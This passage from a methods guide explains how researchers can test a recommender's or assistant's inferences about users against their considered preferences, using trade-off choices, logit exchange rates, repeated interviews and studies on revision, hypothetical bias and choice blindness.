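The disclosure comes next. For regret, it might read: "The day after using this feed, viewers wished they had not watched 3 of every 10 posts." This wording includes a number, who supplied it and when. Delayed consequences need the most care because people can't see them in the feed itself. If nobody knows how a feed affects sleep, the disclosure should state that or give a range, since people who rely on an invented figure are not making an informed choice. People then answer questions about which feed they would want on an ordinary weeknight.

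In most pairs, neither feed should be better in every respect. One or two pairs with a clearly better feed are enough, since they mainly show whether the user is paying attention. The other pairs should vary how much the user has to give up. A user who gives up a little entertainment to avoid a lot of regret reveals less about their preferences than one who hesitates because the gain and loss are closely matched.

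Before anyone chooses, the researchers test whether people can use the facts by asking how many posts a person who watches 40 in an evening should expect to regret in each feed. This is a better test of understanding than asking them to repeat a percentage. People who answer wrongly can reread the disclosure and try again. Researchers should report separately on those who still get it wrong, because dropping them without saying so leaves a sample selected for skill at answering test questions.

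People then choose one feed from each pair or answer "I can't compare these". The order of the pairs and the side on which each feed appears are random. A few pairs should appear twice, in different words.

Afterwards, the researchers show people any of their answers that conflict, such as preferring feed A to B, B to C, and C to A. People can change one or more of these answers or leave them all alone. The researchers keep both the original and the revised answers, because a revision may reflect either better thinking or a wish to look sensible. Finally, they estimate how much weight people put on each attribute.

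### From choices to a rate of exchange

The usual method is the logit model. It gives each feed a value V, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights, and assumes that the probability of choosing feed A over feed B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's value is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Developers use the same formula to turn people's ratings of an assistant's answers into scores. Here the value is broken down into attributes, so researchers can see where it comes from. A computer searches for the weights that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

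Suppose the search gives +0.4 for each point of entertainment on a ten-point scale and −0.08 for each percentage point of posts later regretted. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8 points | 6 points |
| Posts later regretted | 30% | 15% |
| Value | 0.4 × 8 − 0.08 × 30 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 6 − 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 |
| Predicted share of choices | 40% | 60% |

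People spend longer on feed A because it is more entertaining, and they regret it too late to shorten the visit. A model trained on watch time therefore ranks A above B, although people who know about the regret choose B about 60% of the time.

The ratio of the two weights, 0.4 to 0.08, is 5, so one point of entertainment is worth 5 percentage points of regretted posts. Feed A's two-point lead in entertainment is therefore worth 10 percentage points, which doesn't make up for its having 15 percentage points more regretted posts. If the platform cut the regretted posts in feed A from 30% to 25%, the two feeds would be equally attractive. A platform could use this result to improve feed A instead of replacing it.

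Researchers can also see the rate in the choices before they fit a model. Suppose one feed is always two points more entertaining than the other, but people regret more of its posts, and researchers vary the size of that difference.

| Extra regretted posts in the more entertaining feed | Predicted share choosing it |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 60% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 25 | 23% |

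Choices split evenly at 10 percentage points, so two points of entertainment are worth 10 percentage points of regret. A constant exchange rate would be the wrong model if real answers did not fall steadily down such a table. For example, some users might tolerate regret up to a limit and then reject the feed no matter how entertaining it is.

Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the exchange rate at 5 but raises the predicted share for feed B from 60% to 98%. Large weights can mean that people feel strongly or that they answer very consistently, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. It is therefore safer to compare exchange rates between groups of users than to compare raw weights.

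A predicted 60% share for B can also describe very different populations. Every user might be torn and lean slightly towards B, or six in ten might always want B while the rest always want A. To check what a system has inferred about one person, researchers need that person's own weights. They can ask each person many questions, or ask fewer and use other people's answers to fill the gaps. The second method makes a short questionnaire workable, but it pulls everyone's estimate towards the average, which makes unusual users harder to detect.

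### When people see their own inconsistencies

The revision step assumes that people who notice a conflict in their answers will correct it in favour of what they really want. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on gambles, where economists can say exactly which answers conflict.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investments that would fix their yearly spending in retirement. The students first had to score almost perfectly on a quiz about the diagrams used in the study. They then made 37 choices, many of which repeated an earlier choice in another form. For example, a plan might appear once as a two-stage gamble and once as a single gamble with the same overall chances. When a student's answers conflicted, the software displayed both with a question about whether the situations were different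 enough to justify different choices. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

As a control, the software also asked students to reconsider some pairs that already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made revisions after 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and only 1.9% of the control pairs. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

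The 1.9% shows that students didn't change their answers just because they were asked about them. It doesn't rule out a wish to appear consistent, since students whose answers already agreed had no inconsistency to fix. Comparing the two sessions is more informative. Students' choices agreed across sessions 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% after it. If they had revised only to appear consistent, they could have settled on a different set of consistent answers in each session. The increase is a small step towards settled preferences, and we shouldn't expect any prediction of a student's choices in one session to be much more accurate than the student's own choices in the other.

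When asked why they had revised, students said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake. Another 38.4% of the time, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that the students understood their preferences better. If Slovic is right that questions help to build preferences, it could equally mean that the experiment had produced new ones.

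One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students made different choices at a later stage depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment to get there, and the rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps what they had given up still mattered to them. In a check on feeds, a conflict that remains after people reconsider may likewise point to something they care about that the researchers left out.

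Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used real money and let people decide whether the mistake lay in their choices or in the principle they had broken. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, first considered six rules for choosing between gambles. Under one rule, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants could let it choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. About 85% accepted each of these rules, while only about 10% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite, such as choosing C over A in the same situation.

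Participants then chose between gambles where people tend to break the rules. Accepting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| What participants did | Conflicts with a sensible rule (468) | Conflicts with an opposite rule (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
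| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

The 20% in the last column roughly shows how often people change their choices to fit a rule simply because they accepted it earlier. The much higher figure for sensible rules suggests that many of their original choices were mistakes. This difference disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people and a single, more complicated rule. People changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those who understood the questions less well were more likely to accept the opposite rule. Checks on feeds will usually run online too, so they need a control like the opposite rule.

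Two later studies put the broader conclusion in doubt. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that placing sensible rules next to absurd ones made the sensible ones look better than they were. In their experiment in Bonn, participants saw only sensible rules, and gambles that gave them a reason to break those rules. For instance, the gamble with the better overall spread of prizes had a 20% chance of paying nothing when the other would pay €30. Someone who dreads that outcome might knowingly take the worse gamble. Participants could also reconsider all their choices under a rule together, whether or not there was a conflict.

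Average acceptance of the rules was now about 61%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant brought their choices into line with the rule and accepted it in the end. They counted it as intentional if the participant kept breaking the rule and rejected it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Some of these were probably due to inertia, since a participant who had never accepted a rule and clicked through the revision stage without changing anything would count as breaking it on purpose.

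In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people wanted to follow the rules but saw violations as mistakes only for the two simplest ones. One was the rule about A, B and C above, and the other says that if you choose A from three options, you should still choose it over B when the third is removed. For the harder rules, people may not have recognised the conflict even when someone pointed it out.

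These experiments all concern gambles, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to feeds. Still, they suggest that a check should show people only conflicts they can see at a glance, and should give reasons for keeping both answers as well as for changing one. A user who wants news in the morning and none at night has not made an error. If the check labels those answers inconsistent, some users will agree and give up a preference they had good reason to hold.

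### Choices with something at stake

People can say they would give up an entertaining feed without having to do so. Researchers call the gap between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias, and they have measured it mostly with prices. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. The average overstatement was 21%. Indirect methods, which infer a price from other answers, produced larger overstatements than asking for the price directly, although marketing researchers had assumed they would be more accurate. A trade-off choice is also an indirect method, so its format does not protect against hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a review of 87 economic valuation studies, finds overstatement by a factor of two.

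If people exaggerate every weight by the same proportion, the exchange rate between them stays the same. But they may exaggerate most where one answer sounds more responsible, and "I would rather not regret my evening" sounds more responsible than "I would rather be entertained". Suppose people in the example above overstate only their dislike of regret. If they overstate it by 21%, the corrected weight is about −0.066, and feed B still wins about 55% of choices. If they overstate it by a factor of two, the corrected weight is −0.04, and feed A scores 2.0 against 1.8 for feed B and wins about 55% of choices. The watch-time model would then have correctly identified the feed most people prefer. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of this bias, which nobody has measured for feeds of this kind.

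Choices with consequences avoid much of this problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied whether people would restrict their own future social media use when the restriction was real. According to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, the 2020 experiment involved American adults aged 18 to 64 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. A random group could also use the app to set a daily limit for each platform, which they usually could not override immediately. Some could get more time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others could not extend the limit at all.

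The researchers then offered people a series of choices between three more weeks of access to the limits and various sums of money. Anyone who turns down $5 to keep the limits values them at $5 or more. Turning down money is hard to explain if people want whatever they do, because someone who never overuses an app could close it whenever they liked and would gain nothing from a lock. The bus driver who disapproves of his nightly videos would have a reason to pay for one. His payment would be evidence of what Frankfurt called a second-order desire, and it would be harder to dismiss than a remark to a friend.

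The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) reports that the experiment, with a sample of 1,933 people, also offered a separately chosen random group a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Someone who used the platforms an hour less every day would have earned $52.50. People cut back while they were being paid, and they still used the platforms less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Participants knew about the bonus three weeks in advance, so anyone who expected the habit to weaken with less use had a reason to start cutting back early. Allcott and colleagues found that people mostly did not take this effect on habit into account. People are unlikely to work out for themselves how today's use affects later use, so a disclosure should tell them.

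The published version, *Digital Addiction* (2022), estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate is less certain than the raw differences between groups because it depends on an economic model of how habits and temptation work. It also doesn't show which posts people would rather not have seen. The amount people will pay for limits may understate how much they would benefit, because the paper also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

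Researchers have also paid people to leave a platform altogether. *Digital Addiction* cites two experiments in which social media use reduced people's well-being. In one, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those people reported slightly higher well-being, used Facebook less afterwards and needed less money to give it up again. If the lower amount better reflects what Facebook is worth to them, they had been overvaluing it because they didn't know what life without it was like. However, four weeks away may also have weakened a habit and so changed their preference instead of informing it, and the study cannot fully separate these two effects.

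A check on feeds can give users' choices real consequences without large payments. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid each participant according to one decision picked at random, so any decision could determine the payment. A platform could likewise tell users that it will pick one of their choices at random and give them that feed for a week. This works only for feeds the platform can produce. Choices about any other feeds, including ones users might like best, remain hypothetical.

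### How failures show up in the answers

Five problems are common enough that researchers should plan to detect each of them before collecting any data.

| Failure | How it shows | What researchers can build in |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the disclosed facts | The exchange rate changes with the wording or layout | Random assignment to different versions of the same facts |
| Hypothetical bias | People choose differently when they will receive what they pick | Real consequences for some of the participants |
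| Missing attributes | Adding a fact changes the weights on the others | Open comments, and a version with the extra fact |
| Fatigue | Late answers are less consistent, or people leave more conflicts unrevised | A short session, random order and repeated pairs |
| Pressure to appear consistent | People also revise towards statements that make no sense | Control pairs and deliberately unappealing statements |

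Framing can have a large effect even when every version is accurate. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, students chose one investment plan over another 25% of the time when a diagram showed it as a two-stage gamble, and 43% when the diagram showed the same overall chances in one step. But Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference between people shown gambles as a grid and people shown them as text. Nobody can tell in advance which changes will matter. For feeds, an obvious test is to tell half the users that viewers regret 30% of posts and the other half that viewers don't regret 70%. If one point of entertainment is worth 5 percentage points of regret in one group and 9 in the other, the result should be reported as a range from 5 to 9.

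A missing attribute is harder to notice, because people fill the gap with guesses. Users who learn that viewers regret few of the posts in feed B may guess that it is full of documentaries. Those who dislike documentaries will then avoid it, and the estimate will make it look as if they don't mind regret. Telling a random half of the users what feed B contains would expose the error. Users' written comments can also help if someone reads them before finalizing the list of attributes.

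Tired people tend to answer more randomly. If the questions come in random order, this shrinks all the weights together and leaves the exchange rate roughly intact. Fatigue does more damage when people save effort by looking at only one attribute, for instance by always taking the feed with fewer regretted posts, because they then seem to care about nothing else. Fatigue also affects revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. By the end of a long session, people may decline to revise an answer only because they are tired.

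## Running repeated interviews

A trade-off choice records what someone prefers in one sitting, among options that researchers wrote in advance. Interviewing the same person two or three times takes longer, but it can reveal whether the preference lasts, why the person holds it, and whether the researchers overlooked something the person cares about.

### The order of the questions

To check a recommender's inference that the bus driver wants more true crime, researchers should hold the first interview before he sees anything the system has inferred about him. An interviewer who begins with "You seem to enjoy true crime" suggests an answer, and people readily find reasons for answers they didn't come up with themselves.

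The interviewer asks open questions first, such as what the driver watched last Tuesday, how the evening went and what he would like more or less of. Closed questions follow, such as how many nights a week he wants true crime in his feed. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, warn that ready-made answers can suggest ideas people did not already have. Researchers still need some closed questions, because two open-ended conversations held a month apart are hard to compare.

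Once the driver has answered, the interviewer tells him the relevant facts and trade-offs and asks for his reasons. These follow-up questions should be neutral, such as "Can you tell me more about that?", because a question like "So it helps you relax?" suggests a reason to him. Questions about regret should be about particular occasions, so that he can answer from memory, for example "When did you last wish you had switched off earlier, and what happened the next day?" A general question such as "Do you regret watching these videos?" is more likely to make him describe the kind of person he would like to be.

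A few weeks later, the user returns for a second interview and answers the same closed questions, reworded, with no reminder of what he said before. The interviewer then shows him his old and new answers side by side and asks about each difference. He may stand by either answer, call one a slip or explain that his preference depends on the night. The researchers keep both answers, as they do with trade-off choices. The interviewer should not know what the system inferred, so that they can't steer him towards or away from it.

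### Interviewing people about their values

One existing format focuses on the reasons behind a preference. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but only their wish for a place where the two can talk intimately expresses a value.

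A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how an assistant like ChatGPT should respond to one of three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. Some began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". The chatbot could then ask what good thing that rule protects, or ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value. If the participant couldn't think of one, it could ask about someone they admired for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. About 97% of participants reached a card, and the median time for the whole process was 15 minutes.

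A card for the driver might list "puzzles I can try to solve before the detective does" and "waking up rested". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that a system needs reasons like these to extend a preference to new options.

89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. But each participant did it in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have produced the same values card a month later. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, so the interview may have helped shape the values it recorded. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories in which a character moves from one value to another, and participants judged which value was wiser. They warn that the model's biases may have influenced those judgements.

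To use this format in a check, researchers would repeat the whole interview after some weeks. The two cards will hardly ever have the same wording, so people who don't know which cards belong together could try to match each first card to its second. Their success rate would measure how stable the values are.

### How much answers change on their own

People contradict themselves fairly often even when nobody has tried to change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 paper for the AI conference AAAI, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this by asking members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight details described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session and could attend up to five sessions, with up to three days between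 them. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time to make the repeats hard to recognise.

The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly all the details favoured one patient, and less so when each patient had several advantages.

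Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs of interviews.

The instability also affected models that predict people's choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple decision rule to each person's answers in each session, then sorted people by how steady their answers and rules were. Both were steady for 147 people, and both were unsteady for 153. When a neural network was trained on some of one person's answers and tested on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group than in the steady one. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but this model was less accurate than the personal ones in every group.

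Part of this result was inevitable, because no model can predict random choices. But for the unsteady group, a network trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as more time passed, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions tested. Randomness alone would make a model equally inaccurate however much time had passed, so some of these people's preferences had probably changed within two weeks.

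The people whose choices were steadiest relied on relatively few details, and on fewer still as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been saving effort, and their choices alone don't show which. A system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. The researchers conclude that distinguishing the two requires asking people for their reasons.

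People's judgements of taste are unstable too. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs and then rate 45 of them again more than two weeks later. A model's predictions were closer to people's first ratings than their own second ratings were. The paper suggests that an AI system may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than their future self does. A more mundane explanation is that momentary whims affect both of a person's ratings, whereas if a model predicted the person's average rating, only the whims in the first rating would add to its error. Evaluators can allow for people's inconsistency by reporting normalised accuracy, which requires repeated answers.

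### Why a stable answer may not be a considered one

Test-retest reliability, the agreement between a person's answers at different times, is easy to measure, but it doesn't prove that the person has reflected on those answers. Habits can also be stable. The driver may ask for true crime at every interview because it is what he has always watched. Prejudices are often stable too. A viewer who avoids comedians from a certain region because he assumes they are all vulgar could give the same answer for decades and then change it after watching them for an hour.

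The kidney study gives some evidence that stable answers are not always the most carefully considered. People who took more details into account gave less stable answers, and people who took longer to decide gave modestly less stable answers too. Someone who looks only at the waiting list will answer very consistently because they ignore the other seven details. These are correlations, and people who take longer may just be less sure. Still, a check that kept only the most stable answers would favour people who consider the fewest details.

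People may change their answers because they are tired or bored, so a changed answer doesn't prove that they have reflected. Researchers need to consider what people say about their answers as well as whether the answers agree across interviews.

| | Can explain the choice and its main drawback | Cannot explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | Probably a considered preference | Possibly a habit or a prejudice, so supply the missing facts and ask again |
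| Different answers | Possibly a revision, so ask what changed | Probably noise or no settled preference |

The table is a rough guide because it favours articulate people. Someone may have good reasons for loving a piece of music but be unable to explain them, while someone else can fluently justify anything. It also helps to ask, "What would change your mind?" If the driver answers "Nothing" before hearing how the videos affect his sleep, his preference may be stable, but it is not yet informed.

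### Separating noise from revision

If the driver's answer changes between two interviews, the cause could be reflection, noise or something that happened to him in between. Researchers can estimate how much reflection contributes by adding a third interview and a control group. They randomly divide people into two groups and ask everyone the same questions three times, at the same intervals. After the first answers, one group goes through the facts and trade-offs and is probed for reasons and regrets. The control group spends the same time talking about something unrelated.

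This invented example has 100 answers in each group. An answer counts as still changed if the third answer matches the second but not the first.

| | Reflection group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed at the second interview | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Still changed at the third interview | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Without the control group, the researchers might credit reflection with 20 changes. Most of these would have happened anyway, and 12 did not last. Reflection caused an estimated 5 lasting revisions per 100 answers.

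The third interview alone cannot separate random changes from real ones, because random changes can last by chance. If someone answers a two-option question by tossing a coin each time, about half of their changes between the first two interviews will still be there at the third. Questions with more possible answers reduce the problem, and the control group shows how much of it remains.

The estimate of 5 applies to the whole group and doesn't identify which 5 of the 8 lasting changes came from reflection. It is also imprecise. Even if all the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 11. With 1,000 answers in each group, it would run from about 3 to 7. Answers from the same person tend to be related, so researchers need more people, not just more questions.

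In this design, people should not see their earlier answers until the end of the third interview, because seeing them sooner could make the revisions look more lasting than they were.

How long to wait between interviews depends on what the researchers want to detect. The gap should be long enough for people to forget their exact answers. Beyond that, a sensible guide is how long the system will rely on its inference. A few weeks may be enough for a feed that updates every day, but an assistant that stores a memory for a year needs interviews several months apart. Gaps in existing studies vary widely. The kidney study held sessions days apart, Benjamin and colleagues' students returned after two to four weeks, and a follow-up of participants in PRISM, a study of people's preferences among chatbot answers, came after 22 months.

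Researchers can also randomly assign the time between interviews. Once people have forgotten their earlier answers, noise should cause about as much disagreement after three months as after three weeks, whereas real change should cause more. Keswani and colleagues found that, within a two-week period, the decision rules they inferred agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

### Asking people again after they have used an answer

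Users usually rate an assistant's answer straight after receiving it, before they have acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect a second rating later. The extension detected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, and asked the user to rate the exchange. It then waited for an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking confirmation after a conversation about a trip. When one appeared, it showed the user the original exchange and asked them to rate it again.

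Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected both ratings for 71 of the conversations. On average, the second rating came 44 hours after the first.

| Quality rated | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
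| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Every row shows an unfavourable change, since a higher harmfulness rating is worse. Only the change in trust has a p-value below the usual threshold of .05, and this evidence is weak. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real tendency to change. With five independent tests at that threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .01, well below the p-value of .045 for trust.

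The number of people matters more than the number of ratings. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be almost impossible by chance if each rating were independent, yet the p-value is .068. This is probably because the tests compared each person's average ratings. If only four people's averages changed and all four fell, the usual approximation for this kind of test gives .068. A result based on so few people depends heavily on who took part.

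BITE also departed from the protocol above in ways that could change people's ratings. The second prompt reminded people of the exchange and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which may suggest that they should. The study had no control group to show how much ratings drift anyway. The 111 conversations without a second rating may have differed from the rest, for example because they had no later consequences.

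The participants' explanations are more persuasive than the statistics. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a ChatGPT answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than expected, although that conversation was not among the rated ones. A third raised a rating after reading several papers on the same subject. Each person later learned something they could not have taken into account in an immediate rating, however carefully they thought about it.

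### Human and AI interviewers

Interviewing hundreds of people several times takes many hours of skilled work, so researchers have begun to use language models as interviewers. Wuttke and colleagues used one to interview people in Germany about migration policy for about ten minutes, by voice or typed chat. They instructed it to stay neutral, listen actively and follow up without steering. Participants rated it above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity and impartiality, and fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour.

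The interviews revealed differences that a survey missed. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, held similar positions on an 11-point scale from easing to restricting immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters talked about. A recommender could likewise correctly infer that two viewers want less political news but miss that one finds it upsetting and the other finds it dull.

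Losing participants is a bigger problem when each person has to come back. The study assigned 1,039 people to an interview and ended up with 571 usable cases. About a quarter were lost because participants had to type an identification number by hand, which is easy to fix. Others dropped out, especially when they had to use voice. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. If those who leave are busier or less sure of their views than those who stay, the remaining answers will make people's preferences look more settled than they are.

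Whether people speak or type also affects their answers. People said about twice as much by voice as in text chat, and their chat answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange. Most people chose chat when they could. Letting each person choose a mode and keeping to it in every interview avoids mistaking the effect of switching modes for a change in the person's preferences.

The model conducting the interviews must also stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study began, and the team tried it in place of GPT-4o. With the same instructions, GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o. If a developer replaced the model between a person's first and second interviews, that change alone could alter the person's answers.

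Interviews don't always help a system predict what people like. In the photograph study, participants answered 35 questions from an AI interviewer about their tastes. The system's average error in predicting ratings from 1 to 5 was 0.549 with the interviews and 0.552 without them. That difference is tiny, though Abe and colleagues call the interviews crucial because the system didn't significantly outperform an image-only model without them. The system already had at least 200 ratings from each person, and interviews might help more where ratings are scarce.

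People also misjudge each other's preferences. In the same study, participants predicted a stranger's ratings from 255 of that person's earlier ratings and a summary of the interview. They did worse than any of the AI models, and their errors were biased towards their own tastes. An interviewer who loves true crime may similarly read more enthusiasm into the driver's answers than he meant to express. Having two people code each transcript separately would catch some of these errors.

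The assistant whose inference is being tested should not conduct the interview, because it may have the inference in its memory and its follow-up questions could lead the user back to that inference.

### Answers that the interview creates

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The driver might tell an interviewer that he would like more documentaries but never watch one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts, and knowing they were being studied, may have made participants more critical of the chatbots. Talking to a machine may be less embarrassing than talking to a person, but Wuttke and colleagues did not compare their AI with human interviewers. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an AI or a human interviewer. They could also give some people the feed they ask for, as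 in trade-off choices with real consequences.

People shown their earlier answers may not notice if the record is wrong, and may even explain answers they never gave. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had just rejected. According to a later paper by Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

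In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of task developers use to train assistants. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one from each. In a fifth of cases, the next page showed the rejected answer labelled as their choice and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One had preferred an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

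These figures probably exaggerate the danger when people are checking claims about their own lives. Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text and could not go back to compare the two answers. People notice more reversals when they care about the subject. Wu cites an experiment on moral attitudes in which participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. The driver knows his own evenings well and would probably object if an interviewer claimed that he hated detective stories, but he may not object to a claim that he prefers "gripping" stories to "absorbing" ones.

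Choice blindness is a further reason to mix in some summaries that people ought to reject. If participants accept 90% of accurate summaries but also 60% of summaries that belong to somebody else, their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it would seem from the 90% alone. Interviewers should warn people that some of the summaries will be wrong, and show them their original answers in full next to the options they turned down.

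The warning also protects participants, because false feedback can change what they want. Wu cites experiments in which researchers presented people with a face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and people's later choices favored that face. In others, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how they intended to vote. An interviewer who misquotes the driver at the second interview could therefore change his preference and then record the changed preference at the third.

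Honest questions can affect people too. One BITE participant became warier of flattering answers from chatbots because the surveys kept asking about them, and another reported becoming more aware of their own AI use. Similarly, an interview about late-night videos might lead the driver to watch fewer of them, making the recommender's inference look wrong even though it was right before the interview. A platform can measure this effect by choosing at random whom to interview and comparing their later viewing with that of similar users it didn't interview. It should test an inference made before the first interview, so that the interview cannot have affected it.

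## Comparing the inference with the reference measure

Suppose researchers have saved what a system inferred about each user and have since collected two rounds of considered answers from the same people. Simply counting how often the inferences match the answers can make the system look better or worse than it is. Random variation in people's answers lowers the count even for a good system, while a poor system gets extra matches from tastes that nearly everyone shares.

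### Matching the level of description

The profile entry "likes politics" doesn't predict whether the bus driver would choose a report on the council budget or a clip of two politicians shouting at each other, since either choice would fit. Researchers who score the profile against that choice are mostly testing their own guess about what the entry implies.

The best solution is to put the same questions to the system and the user. A recommender can score both feeds in every pair from the trade-off task, and an assistant can predict which one the user will pick. Researchers can then fit the logit model to both sets of picks and compare the exchange rates. In the earlier invented example, users would accept 5 more percentage points of regretted posts for one more point of entertainment. If the system's picks imply a rate of 20, the system is right that users will accept some regret for more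 entertainment, but it overestimates how much by a factor of four.

When a system stores only a broad statement about a user, researchers can check it against the average of many choices. They might show the driver 40 pairs of posts, each with one political post and one equally popular post on another subject, and see whether he picks politics more often than most people do.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that the level at which a quality is described can determine whether people's stated priorities match their ratings. They used PRISM data on 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities of chatbot answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe, and had then rated actual answers. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure factual content.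 People who cared more about a quality did not give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on these text measures (average coefficient 0.00). But they did give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality (average coefficient 0.85). The first result more likely reflects poor text measures than a lack of connection between people's stated priorities and what they reward, since counting numbers and capitalised words is a poor way to measure what people mean by "factual". Averaging over many people's perceptions may also have helped the second measure.

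Some users will answer "I can't compare these" for some pairs. Researchers should leave those pairs out of the agreement rate and report the system's confidence on them separately.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Suppose a recommender gives 200 users a score for interest in local news, and the score has a correlation of 0.45 with the interest they express in interviews. Both measures contain noise. If the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, it widens the spread of each measure without adding to what they share, so the observed correlation is lower than the true one. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the correction in 1904:

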